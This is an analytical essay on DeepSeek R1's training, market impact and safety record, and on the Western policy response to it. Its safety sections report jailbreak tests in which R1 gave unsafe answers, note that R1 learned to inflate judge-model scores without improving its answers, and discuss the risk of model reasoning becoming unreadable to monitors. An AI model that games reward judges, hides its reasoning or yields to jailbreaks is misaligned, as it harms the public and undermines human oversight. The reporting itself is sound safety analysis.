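# Western policy after DeepSeek R1: a competition shock rather than a risk signal

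## DeepSeek R1 and American AI policy in January 2025

The Chinese company DeepSeek released the large language model R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, which means it writes out long intermediate steps before it answers. On tests of mathematics and programming, it scored about as well as o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. DeepSeek charged a small fraction of OpenAI's price and let anyone download the model.

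American technology shares fell sharply a week after R1's release. Over the following months, Western governments promoted their own AI industries, argued over chip sales to China and banned DeepSeek's products from official devices. Hardly any placed new safety duties on AI developers. Officials may have seen R1 as a rival's success and therefore chosen policies to help them compete. Or they may have already chosen those policies, and R1 changed little. To judge between these explanations, it helps to know what DeepSeek released, how it trained the model and which American policies were in force when R1 was released.

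### The company and the release

Liang Wenfeng, a co-founder of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer, set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in July 2023 with the fund's money. He was buying Nvidia processors in bulk by 2021, and he reportedly had 10,000 A100 chips before the United States restricted such sales to China. By January 2025 DeepSeek had published several models, including V2 in May 2024 and V3 that December, and it had offered a preview of R1 online since November 2024.

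On 20 January DeepSeek (2025) released R1, a technical paper, a free chat service and a paid interface for programmers. It published the model's trained parameters, or open weights, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter the model, but it did not publish the training data. R1's MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software, allows commercial use and modification. DeepSeek also allowed customers to use R1's outputs for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. It released six smaller models that it had distilled from R1 by training Chinese and American open models (Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama) on text from R1.

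The full R1 model has 671 billion parameters and needs a rack of expensive processors, but the smallest distilled version has 1.5 billion and runs on a laptop. A company can switch off its chat service but cannot recall weights that other people have copied, which matters for any policy that relies on correcting a model after release.

DeepSeek charged programmers $0.55 per million tokens (word fragments) of input to R1 and $2.19 per million of output. VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1* listed o1 at $15 and $60, about 27 times as much for each. These are customer prices, separate from what DeepSeek spent on training, which is disputed.

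### R1 beside o1

OpenAI had introduced o1 four months earlier in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). Its engineers used reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, to make the model work through problems at length. They found that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more computation when answering. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI showed users only a summary of o1's intermediate steps. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and keeping the raw steps usable for monitoring. Outside laboratories therefore knew that the approach worked but lacked the details of the method.

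DeepSeek's technical paper, Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), sets R1 beside a later and somewhat stronger version of o1, from December 2024. A selection of the scores:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-4o | DeepSeek V3 | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Competition mathematics, % correct | 9.3 | 39.2 | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | Mathematics problems, % correct | 74.6 | 90.2 | 96.4 | 97.3 |
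| Codeforces | Programming contests, rating | 759 | 1,134 | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairs to real software, % solved | 38.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot | Code editing, % correct | 16.0 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science, % correct | 49.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions, % correct | 38.2 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

DeepSeek described R1 as "on par with o1". That is fair for mathematics and contest programming, but it overstates R1's performance on science questions and is wrong for factual recall, where o1 led by 17 points. The comparison also relies on o1 scores copied from official reports, because DeepSeek had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. DeepSeek acknowledges that its filter for removing test questions from the training data cannot catch paraphrases, so R1's scores on older tests may be inflated.

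Outside evidence supported this, though. On 24 January, R1 tied for first place with o1 and a Google model on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, after the site corrected for style. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, also placed R1 level with o1 on benchmarks. Both models quickly became outdated. OpenAI has deprecated o1, and R1 could not use even a calculator or a search engine, whereas the leading models of late 2026 work for hours on their own as software agents.

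### How DeepSeek trained it

DeepSeek built R1 from the base version of V3, which had learned only to continue text. DeepSeek trained that version on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly Chinese and English. V3 is a "mixture of experts" model, which reduces computation by using only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. R1 has the same architecture and size, so the increase on AIME from V3's 39.2% to R1's 79.8% came from further training rather than a bigger model.

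DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the base model. At the time, developers usually began by training a model to imitate worked solutions written by people. DeepSeek skipped that stage because it hypothesized that human examples would limit the model to human ways of solving problems. Its engineers instead gave the model questions with checkable answers and rewarded correct final answers. For a mathematics problem, a program compared the final answer with the known one and gave 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it ran the code against test cases. A second reward, of equal weight, went to responses that marked the reasoning and the final answer separately. Nobody graded the reasoning itself. The engineers left mathematical proofs out of the training questions because a simple program cannot easily check whether a proof is correct.

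A score of 1 or 0 does not yet tell the training program how strongly to adjust the model. For that DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization, a method that its researchers had published in 2024. The model writes a group of *G* answers to the same question, and the program grades each answer against the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

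Here *r* is an answer's reward and *A* is its "advantage". If four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the group mean is 0.5. Each score differs from the mean by 0.5, so the standard deviation is also 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The program then changes the parameters to make the first and last answers more likely and the middle two less likely. If all four earn the same extra reward for tidy format, the mean rises by the same amount and the advantages don't change.

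A useful side effect of the rule is that the model learns most from questions at the edge of its ability. DeepSeek used groups of sixteen answers. If only one is right, its advantage is about +3.9 and each wrong answer's is about −0.26, so a rare success on a hard question strongly affects training. If all sixteen are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question because the answers don't differ in score.

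Two mechanisms keep the process stable. The first caps how much a single update can gain from making any answer more or less likely. The second penalizes the model for drifting from a reference copy, which the engineers replaced every 400 steps. Older methods of this kind also train a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. Using the group average instead saves the memory and computation that second model would need, which matters for a company with a limited supply of chips.

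The team later published its results in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The paper reports that R1-Zero's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and reached 86.7% when its most common answer across many attempts was counted. Its answers also grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. The model had begun to go back over its own work, although it was not rewarded for doing so.

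How much of this came from reinforcement learning alone is less clear than the curve suggests. *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that V3's training text already contained much worked reasoning, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning may have drawn out an ability that V3 already partly had.

R1-Zero was hard to read, sometimes switching language in mid-thought, and weak at ordinary writing. DeepSeek built R1 from the same base model in four further stages:

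1. Engineers fine-tuned V3 on a few thousand examples of readable, conversational reasoning. They took these from R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and V3 had rewritten. The AIME score of this version was only 59.0%.
2. They repeated the reinforcement learning, with an added reward for staying in one language. The score recovered to 74.0%.
3. They had this version answer many questions, kept the correct answers, and fine-tuned on about 600,000 of them together with 200,000 samples of writing, translation and other general tasks. This brought the score to 78.1%.
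4. A last round of reinforcement learning mixed checkable questions with general ones, for which other models judged helpfulness and safety. The final score was 79.8%.

The last training stage improved the model's answers to everyday requests far more than its mathematics. Its score on AlpacaEval, which tests such requests, rose from 62.1 to 87.6. DeepSeek used the helpfulness and safety rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to raise its scores from the judging models without giving better answers.

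In January 2025, DeepSeek published both the weights of R1 and the method for making similar models, so other laboratories could build on R1 at once. In *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (Gibney, 2025), Lewis Tunstall, an engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face, said that R1 had "kick-started a revolution" and that researchers were applying its methods to other models and to fields beyond mathematics and code.

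### American policy on the day of the release

The United States had no statute on the safety of advanced AI models. It had Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, in the text that the Federal Register (2023) printed, told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing the most powerful models. Companies had to tell the government about:

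- their training runs, current and planned, and how they protected them against intruders;
- who held the model's weights, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model. These covered help with biological weapons, the discovery of software flaws, and the possibility that a model could copy itself.

Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. Companies had to provide information but did not need permission to train or release a model, and a bad test result did not by itself prevent either.

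Until the department set a more precise definition, the duties applied to models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb counts six operations per active parameter per token. It puts V3 at about 3.3 × 10^24, a thirtieth of the threshold, and the later training that produced R1 added little. An American company could have built R1 without having to report it to the government. R1 made it harder to defend the assumption behind the threshold, that dangerous ability goes with very large amounts of computation.

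The order did not settle how to treat open weights. Section 4.6 described "substantial benefits to innovation, but also substantial security risks", such as the removal of a model's safeguards, and directed the Commerce Department to consult the public. The department's July 2024 report recommended that the government monitor the risks and did not call for restrictions.

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, the day DeepSeek released R1, and revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists 78 measures of the previous administration, and Order 14110 is the fifty-ninth. The preamble criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. CIO Dive later reported that Trump regarded the duty to submit safety tests as overly burdensome and hostile to innovation.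 The revocation did not replace the old duties. Executive Order 14179 set out the new direction three days later.

The revocation came on the same day as R1's release but cannot have been a response to it. Few politicians had heard of R1 that Monday, and the Republican Party had promised the revocation in its July 2024 platform. Any account of R1's effect on American policy has to start with the government's earlier decision to remove safety duties.

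Trump inherited one strong policy tool aimed at China, export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods go to certain countries. The Commerce Department had used them since October 2022 to keep the most powerful AI chips and the machines for making them from reaching China. Nvidia responded by selling the H800, a weaker chip that complied with the rules, until the department restricted it too a year later. DeepSeek trained R1 on 512 H800s. In its last week, the Biden administration also issued a rule that would have extended licensing to most of the world. R1 therefore tested the chip controls just as the new administration had to decide what to do with them.

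### Competition shock and risk signal

R1 was a capability jump, meaning a release that shows markedly more ability than earlier models, or the same ability at a much lower price or from an unexpected developer. R1's price and developer were what surprised people. People choose which features of such an event count as the problem, what caused it and what would fix it. Scholars of politics call this choice framing.

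Suppose a minister hears about R1 and concludes that Chinese engineers have nearly caught up. She funds data centres at home and asks for tighter limits on chip sales. She has treated R1 as a **competition shock**, meaning evidence that a rival is gaining. The natural response to such evidence is to go faster or to hold the rival back.

Now suppose it strikes her that anyone can download a strong reasoning model and train the safeguards out of it, so she asks for independent tests before the next such release. She has treated R1 as a **risk signal**, meaning evidence that the technology itself is becoming more dangerous, and the natural response to that is caution.

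The **sign of the response** is positive if a policy adds safety duties for a government's own AI developers and negative if it removes or forestalls such duties. Biden's demand for red-team results had a positive sign, and Trump's revocation of it had a negative one. Many measures have no sign. For example, a ban on DeepSeek's app on civil servants' phones doesn't change the duties of OpenAI or Google, even if its sponsors justify it on security grounds.

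An official may hold both readings, fearing that China is ahead and that the technology is dangerous, and may conclude that the danger makes a Chinese lead matter even more. The terms "competition shock" and "risk signal" help identify which reading shaped the policy.

### From the release to mid-February 2025

- **20 January:** DeepSeek releases R1. Trump takes office and revokes Executive Order 14110.
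- **21 January:** Trump announces Stargate, a private plan to build data centres for OpenAI.
- **23 January:** Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on American leadership in AI.
- **27 January:** Nvidia and other technology shares fall steeply. DeepSeek's app is by now the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and Trump calls R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.
- **30 January:** Italy's data protection authority orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data.
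- **4 February:** Australia bans DeepSeek's products from federal government devices.
- **6 February:** Two members of the US House of Representatives, one from each party, announce a bill for a similar ban.
- **10–11 February:** Governments meet in Paris for the AI Action Summit. The United States and Britain decline to sign its declaration.
- **14 February:** Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

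## The training cost and the fall in technology shares

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, lost $589 billion in market value on 27 January 2025. News reports that day largely attributed the fall to the claim that DeepSeek had trained its new model for under $6 million. DeepSeek had published that figure a month earlier for its earlier model V3, not R1, and had stated which costs it excluded.

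### Where "under $6 million" came from

The figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and counted the work in GPU-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour. Each trillion tokens of text took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on the whole cluster, so the full 14.8 trillion took just under two months. DeepSeek then multiplied its hours by $2, an assumed hourly rent for an H800:

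| Stage of V3's training | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Later fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

The total is an estimate of what a company would pay to rent the same chips for the final run alone. DeepSeek did not pay this amount, because it mostly runs its own data centres. At $3 an hour per chip, the same run would cost $8.4 million. The estimate leaves out salaries and, according to DeepSeek, "prior research and ablation experiments". Ablation experiments are trial runs in which engineers change or remove one part of a design to see what it contributes.

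The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training costs to a model of V3's size and estimates about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to DeepSeek's 2.8 million. Its dollar estimate, $2.9 million, is lower than DeepSeek's because it assumes cheaper computation. The check relies on DeepSeek's own account of the model's design, but it gives no reason to think the company hid a much larger final training run.

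In January 2025 there was no published cost figure for R1, because DeepSeek's first paper on the model did not say how much computation the extra training took. The *Nature* paper put the cost at $294,000 in September, using the same $2 rent: $202,000 for the experimental R1-Zero, $10,000 for preparing training examples and $82,000 for R1 itself. Gibney points out that this comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. Together the two sums make $5.87 million. "Under $6 million" therefore holds for R1's final runs too, although nobody outside DeepSeek could have known that when the shares fell. *Scientific American* still ran Gibney's article under a subheading that put the cost of R1 at $300,000, repeating the January mistake of presenting part of the cost as the whole.

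News reports left out qualifications as the figure spread. On the day of the fall, *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025) reported in Fortune that DeepSeek had developed its new model in two months for under $6 million, about 3% to 5% of the reported cost of developing o1. Both the time and the cost are for V3's final training run, so the article compared the estimated rental cost of one run with the reported cost of developing a product. A day later, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek* (Meyer, 2025) attributed V3's cost and December release date to R1, though it warned that the cost excluded earlier research.

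### What DeepSeek spent altogether

The best-known outside estimate came from the chip-industry analysts at SemiAnalysis four days after the fall. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) put DeepSeek's total capital spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of running them at another $944 million. They were confident that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on processors. They compared quoting $6 million as the cost of the model to taking one item from a product's bill of materials and calling it the price of the whole product.

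The $1.6 billion estimate is nearly 300 times DeepSeek's figure, but the two don't contradict each other, because DeepSeek and its parent fund, High-Flyer, share the servers and use them for trading, research and answering customers as well as training. The estimate also depends on how many chips the two companies held, which other analysts dispute. The cost of developing V3, including failed experiments, lies somewhere between the two figures. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports estimates from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

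A fairer comparison is between final training runs, and V3's was still far cheaper than those of three Western models. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, cites Stanford University's estimates of their computing cost: $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, $170 million for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. V3's run cost between a fourteenth and a thirty-fourth as much.

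DeepSeek V3's low training cost was less of a break with the past than it seemed. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls fourfold every year. At that rate, the cost of matching GPT-4 would have fallen about elevenfold in the 21 months between its release and V3's, which accounts for most of the difference in their training costs. They also note that Google released a reasoning model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a month before R1 and at a lower price, but it caused none of the same excitement. They think the world noticed the falling costs this time because the laboratory was Chinese.

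### The week's delay

R1 came out on a public holiday, when American exchanges were closed. Shares then rose for several days as Trump took office, and slipped on Friday 24 January. Machine-learning researchers noticed the model at once, but *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026) dates the peak of the broader public reaction to a week after the release. By then V3's cost table had been public for a month.

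On the Saturday before the fall, an analyst named Jeffrey Emanuel posted a 12,000-word "short case for Nvidia", which explained why the company's profits might not last and argued for betting that its shares would drop. DeepSeek was only part of his case, according to Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025). On Sunday DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT at the top of Apple's US app chart, which gave investors evidence that ordinary people wanted the product before trading resumed on Monday.

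Taboga likewise links the delay to the spread of adoption figures and outside analyses. Some people gave Emanuel much of the credit. A post on the SemiWiki forum, *I was wondering how the big Nvidia short happened*, describes online talk of his note as "an important catalyst" and adds that hedge funds were soon paying him $1,000 an hour for phone calls. His note and the app's rise came within two days of each other while the exchanges were closed, so share prices cannot show which mattered more. But the delay makes it unlikely that investors were reacting to the technical results alone, since those had been available all week.

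### The fall and the recovery

Here is how selected shares and indices moved on 27 January. Most of the figures are Taboga's. The Vistra figure comes from a report by Choe of the Associated Press, and the Constellation figure from Gulf News' *DeepSeek’s AI model just upended the white-hot US power market*.

| Company or index | What it is | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Vistra | Power producer | −28.3% |
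| Constellation Energy | Power producer | −21% |
| Nvidia | Chip designer | −17.0% |
| SOX | Index of semiconductor companies | −9.1% |
| Alphabet | Google's parent company | −4.2% |
| Nasdaq 100 | Index weighted towards technology | −3.0% |
| Microsoft | Software and cloud computing | −2.1% |
| S&P 500 | Index of large American companies | −1.5% |
| Amazon | Retail and cloud computing | +0.2% |
| Meta | Social media, developer of Llama | +1.9% |

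Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss of any company in American stock-market history, according to the financial news service MNI. Meyer put the loss across all American shares at more than $1 trillion. Shares in Oracle, a main investor in the Stargate data-centre plan, were down about 15% by mid-afternoon.

A few very large companies dragged the main indices down, but there was no general panic. Choe counted 351 S&P 500 companies whose shares rose that day, and the Dow Jones Industrial Average, which has a smaller share of technology companies, ended slightly higher.

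Nvidia's shares regained part of the loss the next day, rising by about 9% on Tuesday, but they were still about a tenth below their price on the previous Friday. On Thursday the company was worth a little over $3 trillion, compared with about $3.5 trillion before the fall. The shares later recovered, and a year after the fall the Washington Post published Reinicke's article *Nvidia's rally shows DeepSeek fears were unfounded a year later*, on how badly investors had misjudged the threat.

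### What investors were pricing

The shares that fell hardest were those of companies selling chips or the electricity to run them. Power producers had been among the best performers of 2024 because investors expected data centres to need enormous amounts of electricity. Reuters' *US power stocks plummet as DeepSeek raises data center demand doubts* (2025) attributes Monday's fall to new doubts about that demand. An analyst at the bank Jefferies told Gulf News that investors now expected power companies to sign fewer data-centre deals. Fortune (2025) quoted a warning that DeepSeek could "derail the investment case for the entire AI supply chain", because the chain relied on heavy spending by a handful of companies.

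Robert Trager, who studies AI governance at Oxford, gave Meyer a slightly different account. He thought investors had begun to believe in the "fast follower", a company that copies the leaders' advances cheaply and captures much of the profit. If that strategy works, spending ten times as much to stay in front is a poor investment. Trager added that nobody yet knew whether it works.

Neither account involves danger from AI. If investors had feared that R1 made catastrophic misuse more likely, and that lawsuits or strict regulation would follow, they would have had reason to sell shares in companies that develop AI or depend on using it. Yet shares in Meta and Amazon, which develop AI models and buy chips on a huge scale, rose. Such fears would also have given investors no particular reason to single out power producers.

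An event study by Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, supports this reading with a larger sample. An event study compares what a share earned around some news with what it would ordinarily have earned. Zhao used the Fama–French three-factor model, which predicts each share's return from its usual relationship with the whole market, with the gap between small and large companies, and with the gap between cheap and expensive shares. The difference on each day is the abnormal return, and Zhao added these up over six trading days, from 21 to 28 January:

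$$\text{CAR}_i = \sum_{t=0}^{5}\left(R_{i,t} - \hat{R}_{i,t}\right)$$

Here *R* is company *i*'s actual return on day *t*, and *R̂* is its predicted return. A share that falls 1% when the model predicts a fall of 2% has an abnormal return of +1%.

Zhao classed American companies as likely users of generative AI if their managers had mentioned it in conference calls with investors during 2023 and 2024. Her main comparison was between these companies and the rest, excluding those that sell AI models or the hardware for them. The likely users' shares returned 1.2% more than the others', a gain worth about $200 billion across 733 companies. AI providers and their hardware suppliers had an average abnormal return of −4.6%. The users' gain was larger among companies short of money and those with secrets to protect, which benefit most from a cheap model they can run on their own machines. The gain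 did not reverse over the following month.

Zhao's paper is a preliminary draft, and other events in the window could have affected share prices, including Trump's first full week in office, the Stargate announcement and part of earnings season. Zhao repeated the analysis using mentions of tariffs and the election instead of AI, and again using the days before the release, and found no effect in either case. The results could still be biased because the AI companies are big enough to pull down the market index that the model uses to predict returns. Companies that usually swing more than the market would then show positive abnormal returns even if R1 did nothing for them, and many AI users may be such companies.

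Taboga is even more cautious. He reports plain price changes, without adjusting for what the shares would otherwise have done, and declines to treat them as the effect of R1. Shares in companies that sell computing fell, while those of likely buyers did comparatively well, and this pattern is more convincing than the size of any single figure.

### Does cheaper AI mean less spending?

Selling Nvidia because of R1 made sense only if cheaper AI would lead people to spend less on AI. Within days, many investors and commentators argued that people would spend more, usually citing the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made coal power worth using in many more places.

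Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of demand, written ε, which measures how strongly use responds to price. If use varies as price to the power −ε, then spending *S*, which is price *p* times use, varies as

$$S \propto p \times p^{-\varepsilon} = p^{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the price of AI falls to a tenth of its old level, total spending on AI rises only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. At an elasticity of 1, use rises tenfold and spending stays the same. At 0.5, people use 3.2 times as much and spending drops to 0.32 of its old level, while at 1.5 they use 32 times as much and spending rises to 3.2 times what it was.

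Something similar can happen inside the laboratories. Patel and colleagues cite the view of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that developers quickly put any savings into training larger models because a more capable model is worth so much more. Patel and colleagues thought enthusiasts were overdoing the Jevons argument, but that it was closer to the truth than the fear of a glut. By 31 January they already saw DeepSeek's models adding to demand and affecting prices for Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. They also suspected that DeepSeek was selling R1 at cost to win customers. If so, the low price made R1's savings in computation look larger than they were.

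Spending has since risen, as the optimists expected. Taboga reports that Nvidia's revenue, most of which is other companies' capital spending, rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter of 2026. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) describes the $725 billion as a 77% increase on the previous year, which implies about $410 billion in 2025.

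Use has grown even faster. Taboga finds that weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers access many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens at R1's release to 7.5 trillion a year later and 58 trillion in July 2026. The share going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories fell from 64% to 23%, but the volume going to those models still rose nearly fortyfold.

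Taboga calls this the Jevons paradox in practice, which slightly overstates what the numbers show. The formula describes what happens when only the price changes. Between 2025 and 2026, models also became much more capable and began using far more tokens per task, and either change would have raised spending at any given price. OpenRouter was itself gaining customers, and companies build data centres partly in the hope of future demand. Investors who expected R1 to reduce spending on chips were clearly wrong, at least through mid-2026, but it is unknown how much of the growth came from cheaper AI.

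### How the loss became political

Trump made his "wake-up call" remark on the same Monday that the shares fell, and Meyer's article reports the $1 trillion loss right beside it. The remarks that Meyer quotes from Trump and from David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, do not mention share prices. Reporters connected the loss to the politics, helped by the timing. Trump did refer to the model's low cost, saying its innovations were good "because you don't have to spend as much money". Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, wrote that day that R1 would probably push the United States towards more support for its own AI developers.

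Investors sold Nvidia shares because AI might need fewer chips, and a similar breakthrough in California would have given them the same reason to sell. DeepSeek was a customer of Nvidia rather than a competitor, and had trained R1 on Nvidia's chips. But a Chinese company had released a product and American companies had lost a record amount of market value, so politicians could easily see the episode as a defeat in a contest between the two countries.

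The fall in share prices would have been much harder to interpret as a warning about safety. A share price reflects the profits that investors expect a company to make, so harm to other people affects it only if the company is likely to lose money through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. If someone stripped the safeguards from R1 and used it to plan an attack, most of the harm would fall on the victims and very little on Nvidia's shareholders. An official who judged R1 by the stock market would therefore learn a good deal about the threat to American profits and almost nothing about the threat to the public. New safety duties would also add to AI companies' costs and might push their shares down further, so an official worried about the losses of 27 January had a reason to avoid them.

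## What R1 showed about safety

Some of the evidence on how far R1 endangered the public, which share prices did not measure, was in DeepSeek's own technical paper. Commentators tended to conflate three issues. The first was weak safeguards, since R1 answered requests that most developers want a model to refuse. The second was dangerous ability, as some people thought R1's answers could help someone do serious harm that they could not have managed otherwise. The third was Chinese influence, which worried many people either because R1's answers followed the Communist Party's line or because DeepSeek's app sent users' data to China.

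A model can have any of these problems without the others. For example, a model that answers every question about explosives but gets the chemistry wrong has weak safeguards but little dangerous ability.

### Reasoning that people cannot read

DeepSeek's experimental model, R1-Zero, sometimes switched between English and Chinese while reasoning. The reward that the engineers added to keep R1 to one language was a simple proportion:

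$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{words in the target language}}{\text{all words in the reasoning}}$$

Reasoning that was 80% in the target language earned a language reward of 0.8, which the engineers added to the reward for a correct answer. They measured the effect on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, this model increasingly mixed languages during training without the language reward, but kept to one language with it. The language reward left the model's mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered its coding scores.

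In the Time article *DeepSeek's hidden warning for AI safety*, Perrigo (2025) explained why this alarmed some researchers. Safety teams look through a model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous behaviour. Training that rewards only correct answers does nothing to keep that reasoning readable. If a shorthand that people couldn't read led to more correct answers, training would favour it, and safety teams would lose one of their best tools.

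R1-Zero is weak evidence that this had begun. People can read both English and Chinese, and DeepSeek attributed the mixing to the base model's training text, which was mostly in those two languages. Perrigo himself wrote that the switching was no cause for alarm. Making the reasoning readable also reduced performance only slightly, in a test on one small model.

Still, DeepSeek accepted some loss of performance because users prefer readable text, not because anyone needed to monitor the model. A developer facing a larger loss might choose differently. The same could happen at any company that trains models this way, wherever it is based. In one respect R1 was easier to check than o1, because OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, while outside researchers could study R1's directly, as they did in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025).

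### Early tests of refusals

Within weeks of the release, security researchers reported that R1 was easy to jailbreak, which means wording a request so that a model answers what it would otherwise refuse. According to the R Street Institute, an American think tank, the material they obtained included malicious software, templates for phishing emails and instructions for incendiary devices.

In the most widely quoted test, researchers at the network company Cisco tried 50 harmful requests on R1, which blocked none of them. The sample is small but enough to show that R1 rarely blocks such requests, because a model that blocked even 6% of them in general would let all 50 through less than one time in twenty.

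The comparison with other models is less reliable. *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, states that OpenAI's GPT-4o blocked 86% of the harmful prompts and Google's Gemini 64%. These figures appear to be reversed. Cisco reported them as the shares of attacks that succeeded, so GPT-4o blocked about 14% and Gemini 36%. R1 still did worst, but the other two also failed to block most of the attacks.

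CSIS also argues that R1 lets people without technical expertise produce working malware. It cites the security company Check Point, which found criminals using DeepSeek to write programs that steal passwords. This shows that criminals found the model useful, but not that it let them do anything they could not already do. Refusal tests cannot settle that question, because graders record whether a model answered without checking that the answer would work.

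### DeepSeek's own tests

DeepSeek published a safety report in the expanded version of *DeepSeek-R1*, the counterpart of its article in *Nature*. Its staff wrote 20 questions in Chinese for each of 28 kinds of harm and translated them into English, for a total of 1,120. They combined these questions at random with 2,232 jailbreak templates. GPT-4o judged the answers, and its verdicts matched human ones more than 95% of the time in a sample.

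| Model | Unsafe answers to plain questions, % | Unsafe answers under jailbreaks, % |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 25.2 | 85.9 |
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 alone | 17.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 13.8 | 29.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.7 | 26.2 |
| o1 | 9.0 | 12.1 |

DeepSeek concluded that R1 itself was moderately safe, comparable to GPT-4o. That is fair for plain questions, but under jailbreaks R1 gave unsafe answers nearly three times as often as GPT-4o. It also did far worse than V3. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, so the difference must come from the later training.

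The filter, a separate program on DeepSeek's official service, flags conversations that contain certain keywords, and V3 then decides whether to withdraw the answer. It works well, though it rejects 87% of the jailbreak requests, and people who download R1 do not get it. DeepSeek tested other companies' models together with whatever filters those companies run, so the comparison with R1 alone is uneven, but it does show what a downloader gets.

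Some of the harmful text was in the reasoning rather than the final answer. On HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, R1 without its filter scored 35% for safety when the graders saw both the reasoning and the answer, and 58% when they saw only the answer. Many of the failures on that test were trivial, such as reproducing the lyrics of "What a Wonderful World".

DeepSeek's ethics statement goes further than most of DeepSeek's critics did. It acknowledges that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, and that better reasoning makes such plans more workable. It also warns that users could remove the model's protections through further training. But the report containing the statement includes scores that DeepSeek collected in April 2025, so it wasn't available when governments first reacted to R1.

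### Amodei's test and Bengio's warning

The most serious claim about R1's danger came from a competitor, Anthropic, which tests whether models will give out information about biological weapons that people cannot easily find on Google or in textbooks. In an interview published in *ChinaTalk* on 5 February 2025, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said that DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other model the company had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever against generating this information" (Schneider, 2025).

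He said R1 had no safeguards in this area, but added, "I don't think today's models are literally dangerous in this way." He thought they might be later that year or the next.

Amodei did not give the number of questions or any rates, and he had an interest in the matter, having argued in the same interview for tighter chip controls on China. One Chinese commentator, translated in ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek, and a Procurement IP Manifesto*, warned against people who use AI safety as a shield for "technological hegemony". The suspicion is reasonable, but DeepSeek's own 85.9% makes Amodei's account easy to believe. He also said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods, which suggests that he wasn't interested only in holding the company back.

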